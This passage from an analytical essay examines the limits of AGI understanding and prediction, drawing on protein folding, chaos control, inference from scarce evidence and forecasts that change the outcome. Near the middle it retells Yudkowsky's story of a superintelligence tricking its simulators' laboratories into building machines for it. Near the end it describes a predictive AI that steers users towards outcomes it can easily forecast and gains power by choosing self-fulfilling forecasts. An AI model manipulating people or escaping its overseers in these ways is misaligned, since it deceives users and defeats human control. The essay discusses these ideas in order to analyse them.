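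Similarly, astronomers predicted the positions of planets for over a thousand years using circles that moved on other circles, without knowing the laws behind the motion. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares this with a neural network that predicted simulated orbits accurately but did not find the laws behind them. Knowing the laws matters when someone asks a new question. For example, an engineer can plan the path of a space probe with Newton's laws, but not with circles adjusted to fit Mars.

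The philosopher Henk de Regt treats understanding as a skill in using theories. He and Dennis Dieks hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will make the molecules hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise. This is close to what Hayek meant by predicting a pattern. No biologist can recognise consequences in this way by looking at AlphaFold's 93 million parameters. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, therefore call AlphaFold an oracle, which gives correct answers but no direct understanding.

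Lawrence and colleagues discuss two other accounts. Daniel Wilkenfeld measures understanding by how much correct information a thinker can generate from a small store. AlphaFold does fairly well by this standard. Its parameters take up less than half a gigabyte, and the structures it has predicted for over 200 million proteins take up about 23 terabytes, though a fair count of the store would include about two terabytes of sequence databases that it also uses. AlphaFold does worse on Finnur Dellsén's account, in which understanding requires a model of what depends on what. When a mutation makes a real protein unstable, AlphaFold2 often still predicts nearly the normal shape, so it can't be relied on for some of the "what if" questions that matter most to a doctor.

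Krenn and colleagues also ask how anyone could tell that a machine had understood something. They say a machine has gained understanding if it can recognise the consequences of a theory without exact computation and use them in a new context, or if it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. They turn the second condition into a test. A human or machine teacher explains a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions both. The teacher passes if the referee can't distinguish between the quality of the teacher's explanations and the student's. In 2022 they knew of no machine that had acquired new scientific understanding by itself.

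They go on to say that a machine which truly understands something will always be able to explain it to people. This does not follow from their conditions, which are only *sufficient* for understanding. A mathematician who fails to teach calculus to a five-year-old still understands calculus, and an AGI might similarly understand things it cannot explain to us. Deutsch would disagree, because he thinks people can understand anything that can be understood. A footnote in the paper suggests avoiding the problem by allowing the student and the referee to be machines too.

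By late 2026 general-purpose language models had nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to AlphaFold. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that GPT-6 models can design new proteins with only reasoning and ordinary programming tools, and that their written reasoning appears to draw on physics, chemistry and biology. Of 322 proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs, 35 attached to their intended targets in the laboratory, although specialised programs had supplied the amino acid sequences and helped to choose the candidates. But the models are poor at predicting the shape of a whole protein. Head Topics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* reports that, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-6.2 averaged 0.26 and a newer internal model 0.38, compared with 0.93 for a specialised program.

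Zheng (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that AI agents writing their own code could predict protein structures reasonably well with access to databases of known proteins, but did much worse without them. So knowing the principles of chemistry is not yet enough to work out a protein's shape. Whether the models have learned those principles is also disputed. According to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, some scientists suspect that the models partly reproduce their training data.

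### Models that nobody can summarise

A model that no human can read may still have a short summary that a better reasoner could find. Krenn and colleagues describe a network that learned to predict the motion of planets and moons from thirty years of astronomical data. A second program then searched for a formula that reproduced what the network had learned, and came up with Newton's law of gravitation. (The researchers had to build in several symmetries and other physical laws, so the programs did not start from nothing.)

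Chess, by contrast, may have no compact theory. rfarell describes a network of 270 million parameters that learned to imitate the judgements of Stockfish, a leading chess program. The network plays fast games at grandmaster level without looking ahead, though it is still weaker than Stockfish, which does look ahead. Nobody has found a small formula that judges positions as well as the network. If none exists, an AGI would also need a large model, a long search or both to play chess, and it could not sum up what it knew in a page, for people or for itself.

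There is usually no way to know whether a model has a compact summary. No program can find the shortest description of every set of data, so a failed search for a summary does not prove that none exists. Many models that people cannot understand today may have summaries that an AGI would discover.

Some writers would deny that anyone understands a system without such a summary. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that intelligence consists in doing "more with less", as when a mathematician explains many things with a few ideas, and compares language models to a vast collection of calculators. This is a reasonable use of the word "intelligence", and it explains why scientists value compact theories. But if a system has no short description, nobody can do more with less, though some reasoners can still make better use of a long description than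 others. An AGI with a large model of the system could answer "what if" questions by changing the inputs and running the model again, provided the model had learned what causes what.

### Steering what one cannot forecast

A thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees without a weather forecast. It measures the temperature, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. This method, called feedback, can work even on a chaotic system.

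The doubling rule from the discussion of chaos shows how. It turns 1/3 into 2/3 and then back into 1/3. A system that started exactly at 1/3 would alternate between the two for ever, but the slightest error soon carries it away. Suppose a controller can measure the number to within 0.0005 and can add a small amount *u* at each step:

next *x* = 2*x* + *u*, without the whole-number part

If the measured distance from the target is *d*, the controller sets *u* = −2*d*. This cancels the doubled distance and leaves twice the measurement error, which is at most 0.001. Each step begins with a new measurement, so errors don't build up and no nudge needs to exceed 0.003. A forecaster who measured once with the same instrument and then only calculated could no longer predict the state after about ten steps.

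The physicists Edward Ott and Celso Grebogi and the mathematician James Yorke published a general method of this kind in 1990. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many repeating motions, all unstable, and sooner or later it comes close to each one. The method is to choose one of these motions, wait until the system is near it, and then hold the system there by slightly adjusting something such as a voltage. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed that this can be done using past measurements, without knowing the system's equations. Later in 1990, William Ditto and colleagues used the method to steady a metal ribbon that was bending chaotically in a magnetic field. In 1992, a group that included Ditto used well-timed electrical pulses to make irregularly beating rabbit heart tissue beat regularly.

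So the controller only needs to know how the system responds near the chosen motion. The sensitivity that ruins forecasts helps here, because a small push has a large effect. But the method can only hold a system in a motion that the system could already make, and it works best when errors grow in just a few directions. Errors in the atmosphere grow in an enormous number of directions at once. The method also needs fast measurements. If the controller of the doubling rule had to act on readings ten steps old, it would first have to forecast ten steps ahead, and it would fail as the forecaster did. A central bank has a milder version of this problem, because a change in interest rates can take a year or more to have its full effect on prices.

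### Making the world simpler

An agent can also change its surroundings to make them easy to predict. Industrial robots can weld cars partly because the factory delivers every car body to the same place in the same position. Manhattan's numbered streets let a stranger work out that 34th Street is twenty blocks north of 14th Street, without the map or guide they would need in an old city centre. Krakauer and colleagues note that engineered systems in general have to keep irrelevant small-scale details from affecting the result. An AGI that could not model a messy warehouse or town might therefore reorganise it.

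Governments did this long before computers. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how officials imposed fixed surnames, standard measures and land registers so they could count and tax people. He calls this making a society "legible" and argues that it often destroys what made the society work.

His main example is forestry in Prussia and Saxony. From the late eighteenth century, foresters there replaced mixed woodland with Norway spruce, all the same age and planted in straight rows, so that they could calculate timber yields in advance. The first generation of trees grew very well in the rich soil left by the old forest. The second did much worse, and yields eventually fell by 20 to 30 percent in some places. The foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood, insects and birds that kept the soil fertile and pests under control. Later foresters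 put up nesting boxes and brought in ant colonies to replace some of what had been lost.

Scott tells similar stories about cities and farms. Brasília's planners laid out separate zones for work, housing and traffic. The city came to depend on unplanned settlements, where about three quarters of its people lived by 1980. Scott thinks such plans fail because they ignore the practical knowledge of the people who live and work in a place.

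The objection is strong against simplifying a system before knowing which parts it needs, but weaker against simplification in general. Scott accepts that states need some simplification, for example to control epidemics, and he blames the worst disasters on planners who also had the power to crush resistance. Factories work well because engineers build them from scratch and know what each part is for. An AGI might not have to simplify as crudely as the foresters, who recorded little besides timber. It could also keep track of fungi, insects and soil chemistry. But the damage to the German forests took about a century to become obvious, and even an AGI could not use feedback to correct a mistake before its effects appeared.

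### Which sense of "understand" the argument needs

The argument from human limits works only if "understand" has the same meaning in its premises and its conclusion. If it means having a compact theory, the argument may well be sound for some systems, because nobody can have a theory that does not exist. But we can infer little from that conclusion about what an AGI could do. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without a compact theory, and a controller can stabilize the motion of a chaotic ribbon without being given its equations.

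"Understand" could instead mean being able to use a model skilfully to explain things and answer "what if" questions, which is close to de Regt's account. Success then depends partly on the user's memory and training, so an AGI could understand a system that no human can. If "understand" means predicting accurately, protein structure is a counterexample to the argument, because a machine now routinely makes predictions that people were unable to make for decades. The argument is therefore strongest for the sense of "understand" that matters least to an AGI's practical abilities.

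A defender could reply that economies are harder to model than proteins, and that no learned model of an economy will ever be good enough to use. This may be true, but the obstacle would be a lack of evidence rather than the lack of a compact theory. DeepMind had about 170,000 proteins with known structures to learn from. Economists have far fewer tax laws to study, and no record of what would have happened if any given law had not been passed.

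## How far reasoning can replace observation

When evidence is scarce, as it is for tax laws, a better reasoner might still learn more from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, made the boldest case for this in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008).

The story is set in a world where the average person has an IQ of 140 and potential Einsteins are one in a thousand. One night the stars start to change, one every second, and each becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. People record the changes as ones and zeros. After about five hours they notice that the sequence roughly repeats itself every 16,384 digits, as the rows of a picture might. The changes stop after a month and a half, and the roughly four million digits form a grid 512 cells wide and 256 high.

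Ten years pass before a second grid arrives. By then two explanations of the first have survived. It is either a flat image of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton like the ones Wolfram studied. The first 128 digits of the new grid fit the five-dimensional theory and none of the leading automata. To avoid fitting their theories to accidents in the data, one group of physicists looks at only the first 32 rows, writes down equations and checks them against the other 224. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate and forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the next three look much as the physicists expect. The senders turn out to be slow, rather dim creatures who seem to be running our universe as a simulation. While three days pass for the senders, humanity has half a billion years to think, which it uses to study their science, trick their laboratories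 into making proteins and build machines of its own in their world.

The humans in the story represent a superintelligence, and the senders represent us. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein was far from using his evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple".

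People overlook things in the evidence they have. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, have unusually thick blood. No paper had connected the two findings. Without doing any experiments, Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a trial published in 1989 found that it helped patients with the more common form of the condition.

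Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), gives a more important example. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. (Some of that delay was probably unavoidable, because nobody showed what CRISPR does for bacteria until 2007.)

### What thirty answers can settle

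Yudkowsky accepts that the amount of evidence limits what anyone can infer from it. On average, one yes-or-no observation can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Thirty yes-or-no answers have 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible combinations, so they can distinguish at most that many hypotheses. Someone who starts with a trillion equally likely hypotheses will still have over 900 left on average, however intelligent they are.

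Most answers are worth less than this maximum. If a reasoner expects the answer yes with probability *p*, the answer provides on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information, where one bit is enough to halve the possibilities. This equals 1 when *p* is 0.5, but only 0.08 when *p* is 0.99. Thirty answers that the reasoner was already 99 percent sure of provide 2.4 bits in total, enough to divide the possibilities by about five. A good reasoner can get closer to the limit by asking questions whose answers are hard to guess, but cannot pass it.

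An observation provides no information about something it has no connection with. A reader of Yudkowsky's story on the blog Overcoming Bias doubted that an AI could deduce human psychology from a video of a falling rock, because the same video could equally well come from any alien species. Some facts, such as what two strangers said to each other in a Roman street one morning, have left no trace in any data, so no amount of intelligence can recover them.

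Yudkowsky compares human reasoning with an ideal called Solomonoff induction, after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who developed it in the 1960s. It works as follows:

1. Consider every computer program that could produce a sequence of observations.
2. Give a program that is *n* bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that every extra bit halves the weight.
3. Discard each program whose output contradicts an observation.
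4. Predict whatever the surviving programs with the most combined weight predict.

Suppose the observations so far are 0101010101. The program "repeat 01 for ever" fits them, and so does "print 01 five times, then print zeros". If the second program is ten bits longer, it has about a thousandth of the weight of the first, so the method predicts that the alternation will continue. No real machine can carry out the method in full, because there are infinitely many programs and, by Turing's theorem, no general way to tell which of them will ever produce another digit.

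But the ideal method learns fast. If the true program is *n* bits long, it will make at most *n* wrong yes-or-no predictions, however long it runs. The weights of all the programs add up to no more than 1, and each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. After *n* mistakes, at most 2⁻ⁿ is left. The true program alone has that much weight, so no other program remains, and the true program never makes a mistake.

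This guarantee is less helpful for an economy than for physics, because the true program has to contain both the laws of nature and every detail that affects the observations but does not follow from those laws. For a planet circling a star, these details are a few masses, positions and speeds. For an economy, they include the plans, debts and beliefs of millions of people. The program would be so long that the guarantee would allow an enormous number of mistakes.

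### What a falling apple reveals

A single uncompressed frame from a modest webcam contains about seven million bits, far more than physicists need to write down the laws of gravity. Titotal, the computational physicist who examined whether an AI could find new materials by calculation, thinks the obstacle to deducing those laws from a video is that so few of the bits depend on them. For example, a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on provides hardly more information than a toy camera.

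Titotal grants that a superintelligence could learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, the pattern at its centre would move more than the pattern near its edges, which would suggest a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame would suggest acceleration. But the twenty-first frame adds little to the first twenty. In Yudkowsky's story, too, the physicists learn almost nothing from the later grids.

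According to Newton, two masses *m* and *M* at a distance *r* attract each other with a force

*F* = *GmM*/*r*²

where *G* is a very small constant. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds it would move each apple by about a nanometre, or roughly the width of ten atoms. (Titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of a slip in the arithmetic, but this makes no difference to the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder.

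A video of two falling apples shows them moving side by side, not towards each other, so it gives no hint that masses attract. To infer that they do, a reasoner who knew nothing about the Earth would have to suppose that something off-screen was about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in view. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. The video also could not show that gravity weakens with the square of the distance rather than the cube, because gravity is only about three parts in ten million weaker one metre higher up.

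In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory. He needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a rod hanging from a fine wire and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Astronomers needed even more unusual observations to tell Einstein's theory from Newton's. They found that Mercury's orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree more per century than Newton's theory allows, and they photographed starlight bending around the sun during an eclipse.

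Titotal illustrated the argument with pictures of an apple and of grass, without telling readers at first that they came from computer animations. The animation software contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so a machine that confidently inferred general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the simulated world they came from.

Yudkowsky could reply that he claimed only that a superintelligence would consider general relativity, perhaps ranking it below Newton's theory. That claim is too weak to show that a machine could rely on the theories it thought of, because Solomonoff's method includes every computable theory before any data arrives. The apple is still a better clue than Titotal allows. In 1907 Einstein started from the idea that someone in a closed box could not tell gravity from steady acceleration, which is very close to Titotal's spaceship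 example. A falling apple can suggest general relativity, but physicists still needed observations of Mercury and the eclipse to find out whether it was true.

### Other people's experience

Another reader on Overcoming Bias pointed out that Einstein could reason so well only because he already had rich experience of the world. A real AGI would also start with much more than three frames of video, since it would have the written records of a whole civilisation.

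In 1748 the philosopher David Hume imagined Adam on his first day, with perfect powers of reasoning and no experience. Adam could not have inferred from the fluidity and transparency of water that it would suffocate him. Hume concluded that people can discover what causes what only through experience. His argument rules out a machine that works out how the world behaves by reasoning alone, but it doesn't require the experience to be first-hand. Adam could have learned about drowning from someone else's written account.

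Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, disputes the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He calls this belief "thinkism" in an essay of the same name on his blog, The Technium. He imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears in 2045, and expects "not much" to happen the next day. He thinks nobody, however intelligent, could work out how the human body functions by reading all the existing literature, because too much of the necessary data is missing. Experiments on living things would take months or years to supply it. Likewise, he thinks physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

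Kelly accepts that such an AI would speed up science and ask questions that no human would think of. In *The Thinkism Fallacy* he adds that imagination and persistence often matter more than intelligence, and suggests that people could supply them. A machine could have these qualities too, so they give humans no lasting advantage. His claim about the literature is harder to judge, because nobody has read it all. Swanson's discovery shows that the literature contains answers no one has noticed, but doctors still had to give patients fish oil to find out whether he was right.

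Thane Ruthenis, who also argued that humans can comprehend any system, thinks people overrate practical experience. In *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, Ruthenis describes a rule of thumb as a record that a certain action tends to achieve a certain goal in a certain environment. Anyone who knows how the environment works can derive the rule of thumb without practising. For example, someone who has just learned how to play noughts and crosses can see that the centre is a good first move, because it lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and a side square on two. On this view, practice is useful only for finding out how an environment works, and there may be other ways to do that.

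Several commenters objected that this ignores the difficulty of discovering the rules, which are given in advance only in games and mathematics. One gave the example of an unfamiliar pinball table with worn bumpers and slight unevenness that no photograph shows. Even a superintelligence could not play it expertly at the first attempt with only a photograph. But it would not need thousands of practice games. It could film a ball rolling over the whole table from several directions, measure how the bumpers respond and calculate the rest.

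Ruthenis accepted this example and argued that engineers could in principle build a rocket that worked first time by doing small experiments instead of launching prototypes. The engineers who built the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 did something similar. They had never exploded one before, because smaller experiments had made them confident it would work. The plutonium bomb had a more complicated design, and they trusted their calculations for it less, so they tested one in the New Mexico desert first.

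Both sides accept that some observation is necessary, but they disagree about how much of it people have already done. Ruthenis takes AlphaFold as a sign that existing data contain far more than humans have extracted, and suspects that they may already be enough to design nanotechnology. Ruthenis admits that this is an informal judgement. But AlphaFold learned from many examples of exactly what it needed to predict, and there is no such collection of working nanomachines. Even with proteins, most of the ones based on GPT-6.2's designs failed to attach to their targets, and only laboratory tests could show which ones worked.

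### Why a simulation needs observations

A machine might try to avoid laboratory experiments by practising in a simulated world, as chess programs practise against themselves. A reader suggested this to the journalist Timothy B. Lee, arguing that the real world, like chess, follows simple rules, which are the laws of physics. Lee replies in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* that a simulation also needs the right starting conditions.

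His example is a Chinese AI that plans an invasion of Taiwan. It would need to know where Taiwan's troops are, which weapons Taiwan and its allies have kept secret, how good morale is on both sides and whether the American public would support intervention. Nobody can deduce these things from first principles. China also could not hold practice invasions to check whether its simulation was accurate.

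Simulation has worked better for driving, where observations are plentiful. By 2021 Waymo, a company that makes self-driving cars, had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Lee found that its cars still struggled in situations that are hard to simulate, such as a police officer directing traffic, because this requires a model of what the officer is thinking. (When he wrote, the company did not carry passengers on freeways without a driver. It has since begun to, after driving many millions more miles on real roads.)

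A simulation can also leave out something that matters. Fuel sloshing in a rocket's tank can throw the rocket off course, but a simulated rocket will have this problem only if the programmers thought to include moving fuel. An AI that knew more physics than the programmers would probably think of more such problems, but it could not be sure it had thought of them all.

Lee is right that a reasoner cannot deduce an army's morale, but it might infer morale from its effects, such as desertions, angry letters home and reservists who fail to report for duty. An AGI that read all the available records of these would probably estimate morale better than an analyst with a few reports. But some of the facts may not exist yet. In early 2022 American intelligence agencies correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine, but they expected Kyiv to fall quickly, and officials later admitted misjudging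 the Ukrainians' will to fight. Part of that will may have formed only after the invasion began, when Ukrainians saw that their president had stayed in the capital.

### Choosing better experiments

An AGI could also make new observations. Amodei describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, invents new ways of measuring things, and either controls laboratory robots or tells human assistants what to do. He thinks critics of AI in biology mistakenly imagine a program that only analyses the data people give it.

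A well-designed experiment can save years. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 water samples contains a dangerous bacterium, and that a test takes a week because the bacteria have to grow. Testing the samples one after another could take 1,023 weeks, or nearly twenty years. A technician who instead mixes a little water from each of half the samples, tests the mixture, and repeats the process on whichever half contains the bacterium will find the contaminated sample in ten weeks.

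An even better method takes one week. The technician numbers the samples from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary and prepares ten mixtures. The first contains a little of every sample whose number has 1 as its first digit, the second a little of every sample whose number has 1 as its second digit, and so on. All ten go into the incubator at the same time. A week later, the technician writes down a 1 for each infected mixture and a 0 for each clean one, in order, which gives the number of the infected sample.

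In this example, reasoning alone cuts the time needed from twenty years to a week. It cannot reduce the number of mixtures to nine, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 samples. It also cannot make the bacteria grow faster.

Scientists often need the result of one experiment to choose the next, and then the waiting times add up. If each of ten such experiments takes a year, the project takes at least ten years, even if the thinking takes no time.

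### Where waiting sets the pace

Amodei uses an idea from economics to ask what holds a project back when intelligence is plentiful. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots hardly help. The limits he lists for intelligence are the speed of the outside world, missing data, chaos and other unpredictability, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

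A simple formula shows how much difference waiting makes. If a fraction *f* of a project's time goes on thinking, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, then the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of them for thinking and planning and four for waiting on experiments. A mind a hundred times as fast would finish in just over four years, so the project would be only about two and a half times as fast.

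To do better, someone has to shorten the wait for results, and Amodei expects AI to improve at this over time. Researchers have sometimes done it already. In the 1990s HIV specialists learned to judge a drug by the amount of virus in patients' blood, which changes within weeks, instead of waiting to see who fell ill. But such substitute measures can be misleading. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, reasoning that this would save lives. In 1989 a large trial found that patients who took either of two such drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo.

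Amodei still expects large gains in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as CRISPR, accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. His evidence is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, that many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier, and that most don't depend on one another. He runs Anthropic, a company that sells AI, and he presents his predictions as guesses. The repeated successes are weaker evidence of skill than he suggests, because a scientist who has made one famous discovery gets more money, better equipment and the best students. The delays are better evidence, because if the necessary results were already published, nobody needed to wait for another experiment.

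Extra reasoning can bring smaller and smaller gains even when all the relevant information is visible. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) tested this with Stockfish, the chess program, on 100 positions from the middle of games. Once Stockfish was examining about half a million positions per move, doubling that number changed its choice only about 5 percent of the time. It was as likely to find the best move after examining 8 million positions as after a billion. The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning. This does not follow, because Stockfish was already far better than any human when its gains levelled off. The test also treated the program's own choice after a four-hour search as the correct answer, so it could not detect better moves that a different kind of player might have found. The paper also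 notes that finding a better move 5 percent of the time is enough to win 60 to 70 percent of games.

How much a reasoner can learn from experience also depends on the field. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala reviews research showing that weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges tend to perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts do not. The difference is probably due to feedback rather than intelligence. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but an intelligence analyst faces a different problem each time and may never find out who was right.

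Experts can infer a lot from a few observations when the signs are reliable. Sotala retells the story of a firefighter whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot and the fire was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and moments later the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he did not know existed.

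An AGI could get some of the feedback that people lack. A parole officer might never hear what became of most former prisoners, but a machine could follow a million of them through court records. Those records would still cover only prisoners who were released, not what those kept in prison would have done if released. The two groups probably differ in ways that the parole board noticed but did not write down. To learn about the prisoners it normally keeps in prison, the board would have to release some of them.

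Sotala thinks an AI could also keep track of more causes at once. When people imagine how a situation will develop, they can usually handle only about three causes and six steps. He mentions a professor who used only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, and did so fairly well. A computer model can have thousands of variables. But the professor's main error was expecting the government to close unproductive factories as ruthlessly as it had promised. A larger model might have allowed for a more cautious government, but the best evidence of that caution came later, when the factories stayed open.

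Some problems persist because nobody will carry out the solutions. An essay in Arena Magazine applies Amodei's question to American health care and defence procurement, and finds that people have had creative ideas for reforming both for decades but lacked the political will. An AGI could have the same difficulty with its experiments. In 2025, for example, it might have proposed giving the new tax deductions to some randomly chosen firms a year before the rest. This would have provided better evidence of how the deductions affect investment than another analysis of old data. But Congress would have had to agree to treat similar firms differently, and a firm can easily take more than a year to plan and build a factory, so a one-year head start might have been too short to show the full effect.

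## Why societies are hard to model

Doubts about whether any machine could model a society usually rest on one of four facts about people. People may act on a forecast they read about themselves, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the weather. They also know things no record contains, have ideas nobody has had before, and do things no forecaster had considered.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

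In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because a forecast with enough authority would lead firms and consumers to act differently, and so change the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare this with a traffic service whose prediction of a clear road leads drivers to switch to that road and fill it.

Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found AI research, showed in 1954 that Morgenstern's conclusion does not follow. (Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published a similar result about prices in the same year.) Suppose some voters like to back a winner, so that when the newspapers forecast a share *x* of the vote for a candidate, her true share becomes

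0.4 + 0.3*x*

Suppose a candidate's share of the vote is 0.4 + 0.3*x*, where *x* is the share a pollster publishes as a forecast. If the pollster publishes 50 percent, the candidate gets 55 percent. If the pollster publishes 55 percent, the candidate gets 56.5 percent. A correct forecast must satisfy *x* = 0.4 + 0.3*x*, so *x* ≈ 0.571. A forecast of 57.1 percent therefore affects the vote and still comes true. The same method works if voters turn against the favourite. If the candidate's share is 0.8 − 0.5*x*, the correct forecast is 53.3 percent.

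Simon's proof also works when the relationship between the forecast and the result is a curve rather than a straight line. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal that rises from the bottom left corner. Any unbroken curve across the square from the left edge to the right edge must touch that diagonal.

A forecaster who doesn't know the curve can sometimes find the right number by trial and error. In Simon's example, a pollster who always published the previous result would go from 50 to 55, 56.5 and 56.95, with each error three tenths of the one before. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a general version, in which engineers repeatedly retrain a model on the behaviour its own predictions have caused. The predictions settle if people's reactions are weak enough. If a one-point change in the forecast moved the result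 by more than one point, the errors would grow.

According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), economists later built the theory of rational expectations on the 1954 proofs, although Simon and Modigliani both disliked the theory. Some critics think social reactions are rarely smooth enough for the proofs to apply. For example, a government might rescue any bank whose published chance of failure is above 50 percent. If rescued banks fail 10 percent of the time and the others 90 percent, any forecast up to 50 percent is too low and any forecast above 50 percent is too high. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

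Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can get around such breaks by choosing between forecasts at random. In the bank example, the forecaster could toss a coin each time and publish either 50 or 51 percent. The government would rescue about half the banks, and about half of all the banks would fail, so the forecasts would be right on average. Perdomo also shows that a program can learn to make such forecasts with about as much data as ordinary machine learning needs. But the forecasts are right only if 50 and 51 percent are treated as the same forecast. Of the banks given one of the two forecasts, 90 percent would fail, compared with only 10 percent of those given the other.

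Perdomo also proves that a forecast can pass every such test and still be useless. In a hypothetical school, each pupil's chance of passing an exam equals whatever chance the teachers announce. If they announce 50 percent for everybody, half the pupils pass and the forecast is perfectly accurate, but it doesn't help anyone tell who will pass. If they announce 100 percent, everybody passes and the forecast is accurate again.

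A forecaster whose predictions influence people can succeed either by learning how they behave or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes an AI system that predicts a share price will fall, which leads its users to sell and makes the price fall. When several different forecasts would each come true if made, the forecaster gains power by choosing between them. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) suggests limiting this power by having the system treat the outcome as fixed while it adjusts its forecast, and then repeat the process. The system would still reach an honest forecast, but without selecting it to serve a goal.

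People's reactions to forecasts do not by themselves make societies unpredictable. A reasoner that knew more about how people respond would be better at finding forecasts that stay accurate after publication, and it could also keep its forecasts private.

### Holmes and Moriarty

Prediction is harder when somebody is trying to defeat it. Morgenstern's example was Sherlock Holmes, who takes a train from London to Dover to escape to the Continent. His enemy Moriarty follows in another train. The only stop on the way is Canterbury, and if both men get off at the same station, Holmes dies. If Holmes reasons that he should go on to Dover, Moriarty can reason the same way and wait for him there. Holmes should then get off at Canterbury, unless Moriarty has foreseen that too.

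Morgenstern and John von Neumann solved the problem in 1944. They gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes and −50 if Holmes gets away from Dover. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, the chase continues and Moriarty scores 0. Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability *p*. His average score is

100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) if Holmes goes to Dover,

100(1 − *p*) if Holmes gets off at Canterbury.

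The two are equal when *p* is 0.6, and Moriarty then averages 40 points whatever Holmes does. By a similar calculation, Holmes should go to Dover with probability 0.4. They end up at the same station with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* quotes the 1944 book's conclusion that Holmes is therefore "as good as 48% dead" when he leaves London.

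If Holmes decides by rolling dice that Moriarty can't see, even a superintelligent Moriarty cannot average more than 40 points. This limit is universal. But people are bad at choosing randomly in their heads. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a simple machine that guessed which of two options a person would choose next. It won about 53 percent of nearly 10,000 rounds against people who were trying to outwit it. An AGI would presumably do better, but it would lose that advantage if its opponents used dice.

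Most people don't try to defeat forecasts of what they will buy or how they will vote, but they may start when a machine's decisions affect their income. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus mentions Uber and Lyft drivers who worked together to make the companies' software raise fares.

### When a new policy breaks an old pattern

People's reactions can make even an unpublished model inaccurate. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that statistical patterns in an economy depend on what people expect the government to do. If the government changes its policy, people change their expectations, and the old patterns may disappear. Perdomo counts this argument, now called the Lucas critique, among the earlier versions of the problem that Morgenstern raised.

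The American tax law of 2025, for example, permanently allowed firms to deduct the full cost of new machinery at once, which earlier laws had mostly allowed for limited periods. Firms that expect a tax break to end may bring forward purchases they would have made anyway. An economist who measured how firms responded to the temporary breaks could therefore overestimate the immediate effect of a permanent one.

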